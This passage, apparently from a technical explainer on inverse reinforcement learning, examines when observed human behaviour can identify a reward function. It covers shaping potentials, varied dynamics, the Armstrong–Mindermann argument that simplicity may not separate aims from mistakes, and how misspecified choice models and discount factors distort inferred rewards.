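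Evidence for an anchor therefore has to come from outside the record of choices. Kang's example is engine replacement in Rust's bus study. Zurcher could say what a replacement cost, but Rust's model also assumes that it cost the same at every mileage. If a worn engine had a lower scrap value, for example, part of that loss would wrongly appear as a change in running costs. Reaching the destination of a trip and leaving a serial story are also plausible anchors, because nothing more happens in the model afterwards. It would be much harder to name an action of known value in every situation of someone's life, since even staying in bed can be a pleasure, a symptom of illness or the reason for a missed appointment.

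### A reward that depends only on the situation

Adversarial IRL tries to learn the potential instead of assuming an anchor. It scores a step from situation s to situation s′ as

g(s) + β h(s′) − h(s)

where g and h are separate neural networks. After training, the observer keeps g as the reward and discards h. Fu, Luo and Levine proved that g then equals the true reward, apart from an added constant, if these conditions hold:

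- The true reward depends only on the situation, not on the action.
- Every action has a certain outcome.
- Enough situations share a common predecessor to link them all together.
- Training has reached its exact optimum, where the classifier can no longer tell the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations.

Kang shows that dropping any of these conditions can bring the ambiguity back. The need for links between situations is the least obvious. Suppose the observer treats each stretch of road as a situation with its own reward. The altered reward of −6 for the north road and +2 for the stretch after A is then allowed, and it still fits the drivers' choices. Drivers on the north road always continue onto the same stretch, so the observer can move 5 units of reward from one to the other without changing any choice. If a side street let drivers cross from A to the southern route, the same move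 would change their choices, because a more attractive stretch after A would draw drivers away from the side street.

The theorem helps explain the experiment in which a simulated robot lost the use of two legs and learned to crawl. The injury changed the effects of its movements, but a reward for being in a certain place would still apply however the robot got there.

People often care about the action as well as where it leads. They dislike effort, pay for what they buy and earn wages for particular work. Rawat and Rust say this is why economic applications rarely satisfy the theorem's conditions. The observer can sometimes redescribe an action as a situation, as with the stretches of road, but still needs enough links between situations. When outcomes are uncertain, the actions must also differ enough in how likely they make each situation. Otherwise a potential can have the same average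 under every action, and behaviour won't reveal it.

### Watching people under different dynamics

The diversion made a forecast wrong, but an observer who saw how drivers responded to it would learn more about their reward. With the north road diverted, both roads lead to B, so whatever comes after B is the same for both and doesn't affect the choice. If 88% of drivers go north, the north road itself must be better than the south road by 2, which rules out the altered reward. Before the diversion, the whole northern route was better by only 1, so the observer can infer that the stretch after A is worse than the stretch after B by 1.

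Even then, the observer doesn't know the whole reward. The penalties for the last stretches could be 13 and 12 instead of 3 and 2, if the rewards for the north and south roads were each 10 higher. But this would affect a forecast only if drivers could skip one stage of the trip.

Cao and colleagues prove that a person's behaviour under two sufficiently different dynamics determines the reward up to an added constant, if the person has the same reward in both. Two different discount factors can also be enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the dynamics are too similar, and the reward remains ambiguous, if one potential under the first dynamics and another under the second would change the reward in exactly the same way.

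*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the condition into a practical test. In each environment, the observer can write the reward of every action in terms of the policy and the unknown values of the situations. The reward is the same in both environments, so setting the two expressions equal gives a system of linear equations, with 2n unknown values for n situations. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when this system has rank 2n − 1. The rank depends only on the dynamics and the discount factors, so researchers can check it before they collect any behaviour. However, they need accurate dynamics, because a small error can change the rank.

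Some rewards fail the test no matter how many environments the observer has. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any model containing an *exogenous* variable, such as the weather, which evolves independently of the person's actions and everything else in the model. The commuter may be happier on sunny mornings, but the weather is the same whichever road she takes, so the extra happiness applies equally to the motorway and the river road and doesn't affect her choice. Missing this doesn't make forecasts of her commute less accurate, but it would matter if she were deciding whether to move somewhere sunnier, or if the observer wanted to know how happy she was.

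Restricting the reward to a few features also makes it easier to identify. A potential that changes the reward separately at every junction usually can't be written as a weight on minutes plus a weight on dollars. But the result then depends on the observer having chosen the right features. Google's adjustments for individual links, by contrast, are flexible enough to absorb a potential. This does no harm in ordinary routing, because a link always ends in the same place and the potential adds the same total to every route between the same two points.

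It is harder to assume that the reward stays the same for people than for simulated experts. Drivers in two cities may have different tastes, and a driver who moves may have moved because her tastes changed. Random assignment deals with most of this problem, though a new rule could still change what people want.

### Choosing what to observe

Demonstrations take effort to collect, and some environments reveal more about the reward than others. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the observer choose where to watch the expert next. The method tracks which parts of the reward are still uncertain, then selects the environment where those parts would most affect behaviour. Because early estimates are poor, the full version begins by sampling each environment in turn.

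Villin and colleagues tested the method on simulated experts. In one test, they generated ten very unequal environments with 20 situations each, gave each method 100 demonstrations, and then measured its worst loss across 1,000 new environments:

| How the method learned | Worst loss (hundredths of a unit of reward) |
|---|---|
| IRL, environments chosen actively from the start | 12.6 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 19.6 |
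| Plain imitation, one environment | 20.0 |
| IRL, one environment | 24.4 |

IRL did worse than copying the expert when it had only one environment to learn from. The inferred reward transferred better than a copied policy only when the observer had seen enough variation.

Another test used 100 small mazes with three goals. Actively choosing mazes from the start achieved the same accuracy with 20 demonstrations as sampling them in turn did with 100. The method often chose mazes in which every goal was blocked. The simulated expert then had no reason to prefer any direction and wandered at random, which revealed that all the open squares were equally rewarding. A real person might instead search for a gap in the wall or give up, and an observer who expected softmax choice would misread both. Villin and colleagues assume that the expert knows the maze and that the observer knows how random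 the expert's choices are, but they also prove that an expert's departure from the model adds error in proportion to the size of the departure.

Choosing environments well doesn't help identify parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. Villin and colleagues prove that the error from these parts can remain indefinitely, even though the rest of the error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. Their suggested uses include robotics laboratories, where an object's friction is easy to change, and driving simulators, where an operator can change the road conditions. Researchers can't vary a city planner's environment in the same way, because they would have to rebuild the city many times.

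### Anchors and dynamics in real domains

Behaviour determines enough of the reward in domains that have a known anchor, or where the dynamics will stay the same or have already varied in the relevant way. Road navigation meets both conditions, because arriving ends the trip and a toll doesn't change where a road goes. Zurcher's job was similar, because he could state the price of a replacement and engines wore out in the same way whatever they cost. A city planner has no comparable anchor, since even leaving a site empty affects the neighbourhood for decades. Each large project also changes what later projects will lead to, often in ways that have no precedent in earlier decisions.

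## Why behaviour alone cannot separate aims from mistakes

Watching people under several sets of dynamics can reveal their reward, but only to an observer who already knows how they turn what they want into choices. An observer who doesn't know this has to use the same record of behaviour to infer both what people want and how they fall short of getting it.

### The easy goal inference problem

In Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano isolates this difficulty by giving the observer unlimited computing power and a complete table of a person's behaviour. The observer must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". This problem is easy only compared with the real one, where most of the table would be blank. Christiano thinks it would be very hard to solve even if the person were making simple decisions in a toy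 universe.

The table already predicts everything the person does, but the observer still needs to know which entries are mistakes. Christiano doubts that describing human imperfections would be any easier than describing all human behaviour. He thinks cognitive scientists might find an answer but are more likely to conclude that the question wasn't well defined. The most principled answer to what the brain is optimising might be reproductive success, rather than the personal aims the observer wanted to identify.

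### Five explanations for one commuter

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalises the problem of separating aims from mistakes by explaining behaviour with a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that takes any reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Softmax choice with a particular σ is one possible planner.

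Suppose the commuter's motorway is now free and takes 18 minutes in any weather, while the river road takes 25. She takes the motorway on dry mornings and the river road on wet ones. Each of these pairs explains her behaviour perfectly, and the last column gives the roads that a flawless system would choose for her if it maximised the reward in that row:

| What she wants | How she chooses | Best roads (dry, wet) |
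|---|---|---|
| To arrive sooner | Sensibly, but she overestimates how much rain slows the motorway | Motorway, motorway |
| To arrive later | Perversely, as if she wanted the opposite | River, river |
| To do exactly what she does (1 for the road she takes, 0 for the other) | By taking the road with the highest reward | Motorway, river |
| To avoid doing what she does (−1 for the road she takes, 0 for the other) | By taking the road with the lowest reward | River, motorway |
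| Nothing (every reward is 0) | By a fixed habit that ignores rewards | Any |

The commuter who wants to arrive later has a planner that reverses any reward it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). The planner −p with reward −R therefore produces the same policy as p with reward R, because the two reversals cancel out.

Most people would choose the explanation in the top row, but the record of her mornings is no better evidence for it than for the other four. Every possible combination of roads would be the right recommendation under at least one of the five explanations.

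### No free lunch

Any reward could explain a person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is trivial, as they say, because the planner can ignore the reward and always return the observed policy. Such results are called *no-free-lunch theorems* because they show that an observer can learn nothing from data without prior assumptions.

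The consequences are more serious for a system that acts on someone's behalf. Its *regret* is the gap between the highest reward it could have earned and the reward it did earn. Suppose the system must pick one of two roads, each worth between −1 and 1, without knowing which is better. The worst possible regret is 2, from taking a road worth −1 when the other is worth 1. If the system tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, and no other strategy guarantees less. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that this limit is general. Whatever policy a system follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible. Without assumptions about the planner, watching the commuter cannot rule out that reward function.

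Observing her in more environments doesn't help either, because her response to a diversion becomes part of the policy. The observer can build the same strange explanations from the extended policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Still, nobody believes that a commuter who arrives on time every dry morning is trying to be late and failing. Scientists in every field face absurd theories that fit their data, and they usually dismiss them by preferring simpler ones. More surprisingly, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler theories may not rule out absurd explanations of human behaviour.

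### Why simplicity may not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A million sevens take one short line of code, while a million random digits usually take a program about as long as the digits themselves. An observer who prefers simplicity can halve the prior probability of an explanation for every extra bit in its program. The argument then runs as follows:

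1. Any compatible pair can be turned into a program for the policy by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
2. The bottom three explanations in the table need only the policy and a few more lines, such as "give 1 for what the policy does and 0 for anything else". They are therefore almost as short as a compatible pair can be.
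3. The perverse explanation adds two minus signs to the sensible one, so the two have nearly the same length.
4. The sensible explanation also has to specify which choices are mistakes, and how bad they are. This takes extra information, so it is longer than the bottom three.

Suppose the shortest program for someone's behaviour is a million bits long, the lines in step 2 add 100 bits, and the information in step 4 adds 1,000. The observer would initially consider the sensible explanation 2⁹⁰⁰ times less likely than one of the bottom three. More data could never close that gap, because both explanations fit all of it.

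Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first three steps for any "reasonable" programming language, but offer step 4 only as a conjecture. The language matters because someone could design one in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible explanation. They call a language reasonable if converting one pair to another never adds more than c bits, where c is some number that seems low enough. They don't calculate c for any language, but they note that in most languages an instruction such as "take the action with the highest reward" needs little more than a loop.

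A NeurIPS reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) objected to this looseness. The submitted version assumed that the extra information in step 4 was more than five times a constant that the paper never bounded. It also showed only that the strange explanations were among the simplest N, where N grew exponentially with that constant. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold, and raised the paper's score after reading the reply.

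The argument works only if the extra information about a person's mistakes exceeds the constant. It isn't enough for the constant to be tiny next to a description of everything she would do, as a few hundred bits would be. If the conversions take 1,000 bits and her mistakes take only 500 to describe, neither explanation is clearly simpler.

### Is the sensible explanation really longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann give several reasons to think the extra information is large. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to specify the size of this bias for each product. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Philosophers and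 economists have looked for a simple rule that separates aims from errors but have not found one.

These facts show that the sensible explanation is complicated and contains information that the policy lacks, but not that it is longer than the shortest program for the policy. A physicist could describe the history of the universe by putting all of it into the initial conditions and adding a law that nothing further happens. This description is only slightly longer than the shortest program for that history. But if the shortest program consists of the real laws acting on the real initial conditions, then the physicist's description is longer than that, and simplicity favours the real laws. Similarly, if the shortest program for the commuter's behaviour first represents what she wants and then plans for it badly, the strange explanations have to contain the sensible one and add a few lines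 to it.

This is a good objection to the claim of proof, but it assumes that the human brain is organised in a convenient way. Christiano describes human decisions as the product of many interacting processes. A short program for them might have dozens of parts, none labelled as a reward, and someone would still have to decide which parts to respect and which to correct. Step 4 is therefore plausible but unproved.

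The perverse explanation is almost the same length as the sensible one, so simplicity can't rule it out. In a sense, the two describe the same machinery. A commuter who seeks out short trips also avoids long ones, and an observer can call length a penalty or shortness a reward. The harm comes only if a system maximises what she was minimising. To settle which label is right, we need only the very weak assumption that people tend to get more of what they want than they would by trying to avoid it.

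### What counts as a normative assumption

Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of belief a *normative assumption*. It is a belief about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and nobody can deduce it from observation alone. Softmax choice is a much stronger assumption of the same kind. The theorem implies that the economists who successfully forecast school attendance in Mexico could not have inferred a planner from their data alone. It doesn't undermine their forecast, because they had already assumed the planner.

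A few weak assumptions that each exclude one strange explanation are not enough, because explanations can be mixed. An observer who rules out pure habit must still rule out the possibility that a commuter follows habit on weekdays and does exactly what she wants at weekends. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the problem also remains if we limit the complexity of the planner or the reward separately, require the two to be similarly complex, or penalise programs that run slowly.

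The observer could ask the commuter, who might say, "I should have taken the motorway." This is good evidence if the observer assumes that she is sincere and understands herself. But her answer is also behaviour, so a planner that ignores rewards can produce it too. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values change with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

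Looking inside the person might help, as their poker example shows. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds two particular tens. He has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. If she wants his money, she is relying on the cards, which make the two tens unlikely. If she wants to flatter him by losing, she is relying on his confidence, which suggests that he has them. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet both explain the call. An observer could tell them apart by seeing whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but would first have to know which activity in her brain represented the cards. In an exchange with Armstrong, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes guessed that even with a perfect model of the brain, we would need another function to extract beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

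Another NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour without experiments on people. That is a fair criticism of step 4, but showing that several planners fit the same policy doesn't require an experiment.

### Trying to learn the biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a computer could learn a planner from data if it had some help. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. An observer who wrongly assumed that the student's bias was to overvalue immediate pleasures might infer that he enjoys writing through the night.

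Their demonstrators were 12 simulated agents moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. One agent planned perfectly. One looked only a short way ahead, two were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them, and two gave too much weight to nearby rewards, one of which foresaw its own temptation and avoided it. The other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network played the part of the planner, and the researchers trained it in two settings:

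- **Some rewards known.** The network learned how an agent planned from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 others.
- **Demonstrator close to optimal.** The network first learned to imitate a perfect planner. The researchers then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations, without any known rewards.

In both settings they assumed that an agent planned in the same way on every grid. To score an inferred reward, they planned optimally for it and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned. These are the averages over all 12 agents:

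| Method | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes softmax choice | 79.7% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, starting close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned planner, with neither kind of help | 2.6% |
| Exact planning formula, with no learned biases | 71.9% |

Learning the biases did better than assuming the wrong ones. But without the near-optimal starting point, the score fell from 86.4% to 2.6% with the same network and demonstrations. This drop is expected from the no-free-lunch theorem, because the network could fit the agents' behaviour in many ways and nothing pushed it towards an explanation in which they were good at getting what they wanted.

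Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed because the network approximated exact planning poorly. For the perfect agent, the exact formula earned 98.1% of the maximum, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. They conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases, but their full results support that conclusion only for some agents. The exact formula also scored over 96% for the two noise-free agents that overvalued nearby rewards, but it averaged 71.9% overall, so it did far worse on others. A better network might keep most of the accuracy of exact planning and most of the benefit of learning the biases.

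The experiment gives little evidence of how well the method would work on people. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a person may use different rules of thumb in different tasks, which would break the assumption that she always plans in the same way. Collecting thousands of demonstrations with known rewards from her would also be hard.

### Stating the assumption openly

Later researchers have mostly looked for better assumptions instead of trying to do without them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that work on more accurate models of behaviour has relied on adding knowledge about people by hand. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023), for example, describes a decision-maker by adjustable quantities such as how flexible her decisions and how optimistic her beliefs are.

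*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) makes a weaker assumption. The observer declares in advance how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best behaviour, then finds every reward consistent with those limits. If the commuter is assumed to waste no more than three minutes, she can't be trying only to arrive sooner, because the river road adds seven minutes to her trip. If the limit is ten minutes, she could be. The conclusion therefore depends on a limit that the observer assumed rather than learned from her behaviour.

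*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning to act well and assumes only that her average regret shrinks towards zero. In general, an observer can then infer only her preferred action in each situation. For example, the observer could learn which road she likes best, but not how large a toll would make her switch. Inferring the rest of her preferences requires a stronger assumption about her errors, such as softmax choice.

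A good fit doesn't show that the assumption about how people choose was right. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) fitted softmax choice to simulated people with known biases. Some short-sighted behaviour matched softmax choice so closely that the fit didn't reveal the bias. With very strong short-sightedness, all the sampled rewards fitted about equally well, which left little evidence about which one was true. Very strong optimism or pessimism was easier to detect, because no reward fitted it well. Villin and colleagues show that more data doesn't remove the error that a slightly mistaken demonstrator adds.

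### An agreed mark of success

In some domains, people agree on what counts as doing well, and an observer can check it without knowing what the person was thinking. A driver either reaches her destination or doesn't, and a chess player wins, draws or loses. These shared standards provide some of the normative assumption needed to separate aims from mistakes, which behaviour alone can't provide. A driver who circles the same block three times before arriving was presumably lost, and the observer doesn't have to seriously consider that she wanted to circle it. A chess player who gives away her queen for nothing and loses has made a mistake, whatever her style of play.

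Knowing the goal also lets an observer study mistakes, as Shah and colleagues' network did when it was given some of the rewards. In a simple example from *GRAIL* (2026), a simulated agent on a small grid had two possible destinations, with several equally short paths to each, and always preferred a particular path. A program that learned these habits from demonstrations identified the destination perfectly when shown 20% to 40% of a new trip, and did better than a method that computed good paths by reinforcement learning.

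An observer who judges mistakes against a standard of success has to use one that the person accepts, since Alice may be playing poker to lose. The standard also helps only with choices that affect whether the person meets it. Both of the commuter's roads lead to her office, so her arrival shows that she isn't lost, but not whether taking the river road in the rain is a mistake. To judge that, the observer would need her to agree that arriving earlier is better.

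Profit is one measure of a company's success, although a founder may knowingly accept lower profits to keep a town employed. A city has no such clear measure of success. If a planner leaves a large square empty in the centre, someone who wants more housing may think it a blunder, while someone who wants a place for markets and protests may think it the best decision in the plan. They can agree on every fact about how people use the square and still disagree about whether the planner made a mistake.

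## How far a wrong model of human error spoils the result

A shared standard of success exposes some mistakes, but the observer still needs a choice model for everything else a person does. No such model will describe human error exactly. Depending on how the model is wrong, none of its error or nearly all of it can pass into the inferred reward.

### Misjudged noise and a habit of driving straight on

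In the unpaved-road example, the observer set σ, the randomness of the drivers' choices, to 1 and found weights of −0.5 for each minute and −2.0 for an unpaved road. If the drivers are more careless and their σ is 2, the true weights are −1.0 and −4.0. Both have doubled, so drivers will still accept 4 extra minutes to avoid the unpaved road, and the forecast that 62% would prefer 10 unpaved minutes to 15 paved ones doesn't change either. Villin and colleagues write that a wrong noise level "simply amounts to a rescaled reward".

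The scale of the fitted reward matters for some purposes. A planner who adds up the penalties of many drivers would count those of careless drivers too little, because their fitted weights are too small. The rescaled reward may also be implausible under a Bayesian observer's prior. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes a Bayesian method, warns that a wrong noise level can bias the learning signal or lose it.

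The error is also harmless only if the noise is the same in every comparison. If σ is 1 when drivers compare two paved roads but 2 when one road is unpaved and harder to judge, the true penalty is 3.0, or 6 minutes.

A systematic bias can shift the ratio too. Suppose the paved road is straight ahead at the junction where drivers chose between the two roads, and their habit of driving straight on adds 1 to the log-odds of taking it. They wouldn't mind turning if they thought about it. The log-odds of taking the unpaved road were −1. The two minutes saved contribute +1 and the habit −1, which leaves −1 for the lack of paving. Drivers will therefore accept only 2 extra minutes to avoid an unpaved road, but an observer who doesn't know about the habit will attribute −2 to the lack of paving and infer 4 minutes.

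At that junction the forecast of 62% is still correct, because the fitted penalty includes the habit. But if the council rebuilds the junction so that neither road goes straight ahead, 82% will take the unpaved road. An app that relied on the fitted reward would also give bad advice, keeping a driver on the paved road when the unpaved one would save her 3 minutes.

Other biases are easier to notice. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated a driver with limited attention, who attended unequally to ice, traffic cones and parked cars. Adjusting the rewards, the noise and the discount factor together was not enough to capture the driver's behaviour. An observer can see from the poor fit that the model is wrong, but the model fits the habit of driving straight on perfectly, so that error goes unnoticed.

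### Which deviations softmax choice tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in a choice model are harmless. The observer assumes one choice model while the person follows another. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward that would produce the person's policy under the assumed model. The assumed model is *robust* to the real one if, whatever the person wants, the assumed model allows the person's behaviour and every reward the observer could settle on is close enough to the person's own.

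They use two standards for "close enough". The weaker one requires the two rewards to have the same best policies. The stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, including bad ones. The stronger standard may be more appropriate when a system can't find the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones, which Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, say is the case in most complex environments. These are the deviations that each common model tolerates:

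| Assumed choice model | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | None | None (the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right) |
| Softmax on Bellman's original values | Any, if the best actions remain the most likely | A wrong noise level only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong noise level only |

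Suppose a driver chooses daily among three roads with rewards of −1, −2 and −3. If she chooses by softmax, she will take them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. But if the turning for the second road is easy to miss, she might take them 67%, 9% and 24% of the time. An observer who assumes softmax will then infer rewards of −1, −3 and −2. The observer identifies the best road correctly, because she still takes it most often, but ranks the other two in the wrong order.

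The habit of driving straight on fails even the weaker standard. If the true penalty for the unpaved road is 2 minutes, the 10-minute unpaved road and the 12-minute paved one are equally good, but 73% of drivers take the paved one.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

Under either standard, two rewards match or they don't, so a trivial error counts the same as a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured the size of the error. They couldn't do this by subtracting one reward from the other, because doubling every number in a reward can produce a large difference without changing any preference, and two rewards with tiny numbers can differ very little yet rank everything in opposite orders.

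Their measure, called STARC, takes three steps:

1. From all the versions of a reward that differ only by a potential, or in other ways that leave the average value of every action unchanged, take the version with the smallest numbers (by sum of squares).
2. Divide that version by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and halve the straight-line distance between the two results.

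A distance of 0 means the rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders.

For the three roads, the first step amounts to subtracting the average. The true reward becomes (1, 0, −1) and the inferred one (1, −1, 0). Dividing each by its length, √2, and halving the distance between the results gives 0.5.

Skalse and Abate call a distance of 0.5 "very large" and say it corresponds to rewards that are nearly orthogonal, or roughly unrelated. By their own formula, though, orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart. In the three-road example, a distance of 0.5 leaves the best road unchanged, and the error would matter only if that road closed. How much harm an error of this size does therefore depends on which choices the system will face.

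### Tiny errors with large effects

In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, though they had presumed in their first paper that it would give one. If the assumed discount factor or dynamics are even slightly wrong, no choice model of the usual kind can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

A route with two stretches shows how this can happen. Suppose the southern route to the goal is a single stretch with a reward of −5. The northern route has two stretches, and 73% of drivers take it, so it must be worth −4. The drivers' discount factor is 0.99 per stretch, but the observer assumes 0.98. These two rewards both fit the drivers' choices under the observer's assumption:

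| | First stretch | Second stretch | Total at 0.98 | Total at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | −1.06 | −3 | −4.00 | −4.03 |
| Extreme reward | +976 | −1,000 | −4 | −14 |

If the observer infers the ordinary reward, the mistake about the discount factor hardly matters. But a system that planned with the extreme reward and the drivers' real discount factor would send them south.

Errors about the dynamics have a similar effect, because Skalse and Abate allow a reward to depend on how an action turns out. A reward might add 10 when a road is clear and subtract 990 when it is jammed. If the chance of a jam is 1%, these average to zero. If it is really 2%, they lower the value of the road by 10.

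Another of their theorems shows that an arbitrarily small change in the policy itself can move the inferred reward almost the maximum distance of 1. This holds for softmax choice and every other model in which the policy changes smoothly with the reward. Suppose two roads are worth −4.00 and −4.01, so that 50.25% of drivers take the better one. If a slight quirk lowers this to 49.75%, the observer will rank the roads in the wrong order.

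This does little harm if the drivers choose carefully, because the roads are then almost equally good and taking the wrong one makes very little difference. But people who care a great deal about which road they take, but choose almost at random, also produce nearly even shares. For them, the same half a percentage point could hide a serious mistake.

### When the error stays bounded

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) also begins with a worst case. In its example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the observer records a single choice, 1. An observer who assumes softmax infers that she likes high numbers. In fact she likes low ones, but she greatly overvalues numbers very close to 1. Because that interval is so narrow, she would rarely pick from it, and her policy is almost identical to softmax. The observer's estimate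 is still wrong by nearly the whole possible range.

Hong and colleagues prove that such a person could exist for any set of recorded choices, provided the actions are continuous, like pressure on a brake pedal. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks would have to fall exactly on the actions the observer happened to record.

They then give a condition that rules such people out. Imagine plotting the log-probability of an action against the unknown weight in the reward. The plot must be a single hill that curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. This must hold for every action, under both the person's real policy and the assumed one. An action that has become less attractive as the weight rises can't then become more attractive again. If the condition holds, then on average

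(error in the weights)² ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The divergence (technically, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much worse the assumed model predicts the person's choices than her true policy would.

The formula limits the square of the error in the weights, so halving the limit on the error itself requires a model with a quarter of the divergence. Hong and colleagues conclude that refining the choice model will steadily improve the inferred reward. But the formula shows only that the limit on the error shrinks, and a particular refinement could still make the estimate worse.

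The unpaved-road example satisfies the condition if the penalty is the only unknown and lies within a known range. The curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the share taking the unpaved road. At 27% this is about 0.2, but at 1% it is about 0.01, so the guarantee is 20 times weaker. The condition can also fail for reasonable people. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid on which moving up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, so the plot has two hills.

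They also bound the divergence itself for specific biases. If the observer's discount factor is wrong, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the mistake. But for someone with five actions and rewards of up to 3, mistaking a discount factor of 0.97 for 0.98 gives a bound of 500. By comparison, a model that assigned a one-in-a-million chance to something a person always does would have a divergence of about 14. The bound is therefore too loose to show that the divergence is small for people who plan far ahead.

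### Simulated and human players

Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than this bound. In the first set, a simulated agent crossed small grids where it had a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction. It could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1, or risk the lava on the way to a goal worth 3. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal. Some agents underestimated the chance of slipping and headed for the goal too readily, while others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. As the agents became more biased, the error in the inferred value grew, but less than proportionally to the divergence.

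The second set used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position. The pattern was the same for simulated players who misjudged the engines and for players who were still learning.

Ten people then played a version with simpler controls. They tended not to allow for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate all ten and used it as the demonstrator. They tested a series of choice models, from one that assumed near-perfect play to one that matched the imitated policy exactly. The error in the inferred position fell as the model became more accurate, and small errors in the model never produced a terrible estimate.

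This is useful evidence that ordinary human mistakes differ from the worst case, but the test was favourable in two ways. The observer had to find only a single number, so a wrong choice model had few ways to distort the reward. Each improved model was also a mixture of near-perfect play and the correct choice model. A researcher improving a real choice model doesn't have the correct one to mix in, and may remove one bias while leaving another that the first had partly cancelled out.

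### Why both findings can be true

Skalse and Abate's theorems are about what an observer can guarantee for every possible reward, and such a guarantee can fail because of cases that almost never arise. Hong and colleagues' formula concerns the average error under a restrictive condition, and their experiments test a few plausible biases.

How far a wrong model spoils the result depends largely on which rewards the observer considers. The extreme reward above is possible only if each stretch of road can have any number. If the reward has to be a modest weight on minutes plus a modest weight on paving, no stretch can be worth +976, and a small mistake about the discount factor has a small effect. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards could remove some of their negative results. They suggest using a set of likely rewards, such as simple ones. A guarantee that holds for the set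 is then as likely to apply as the set is to contain the true reward, and it doesn't protect an observer whose set leaves that reward out.

Skalse and Abate also object directly to Hong and colleagues' work. They argue that the single-hill condition is opaque and that nobody has shown it holds in typical cases, that the formula assumes only one reward fits the data best, and that the squared difference between weights is a poor measure of how much two rewards disagree. These are fair objections to the formula as a general guarantee. The third matters less in the experiments, because an error in a landing pad's position means the same thing however one measures it.

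Neither side claims that more data would help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when people don't follow the assumed choice model, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be theirs. With enough traffic counts, the observer in the junction example would become very confident that drivers will accept 4 extra minutes to avoid the unpaved road.

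### How far ahead to assume people plan

Such mistakes are likely in the discount factor, because nobody observes it directly and, as Skalse and Abate point out, estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. In Rust's bus study, changing the discount factor altered the implied running costs about fortyfold but hardly affected how well the model fit the data.

An observer who only wants to reproduce behaviour may do better with a discount factor they know is wrong. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) simulated experts who planned perfectly with a discount factor of 0.99, on four kinds of grid. They fitted rewards using various discount factors, then counted the squares where the resulting policy chose a different action from the expert's. The best discount factor was below 0.99 for every kind of grid and every amount of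 data they tried, with both maximum entropy IRL and an older method.

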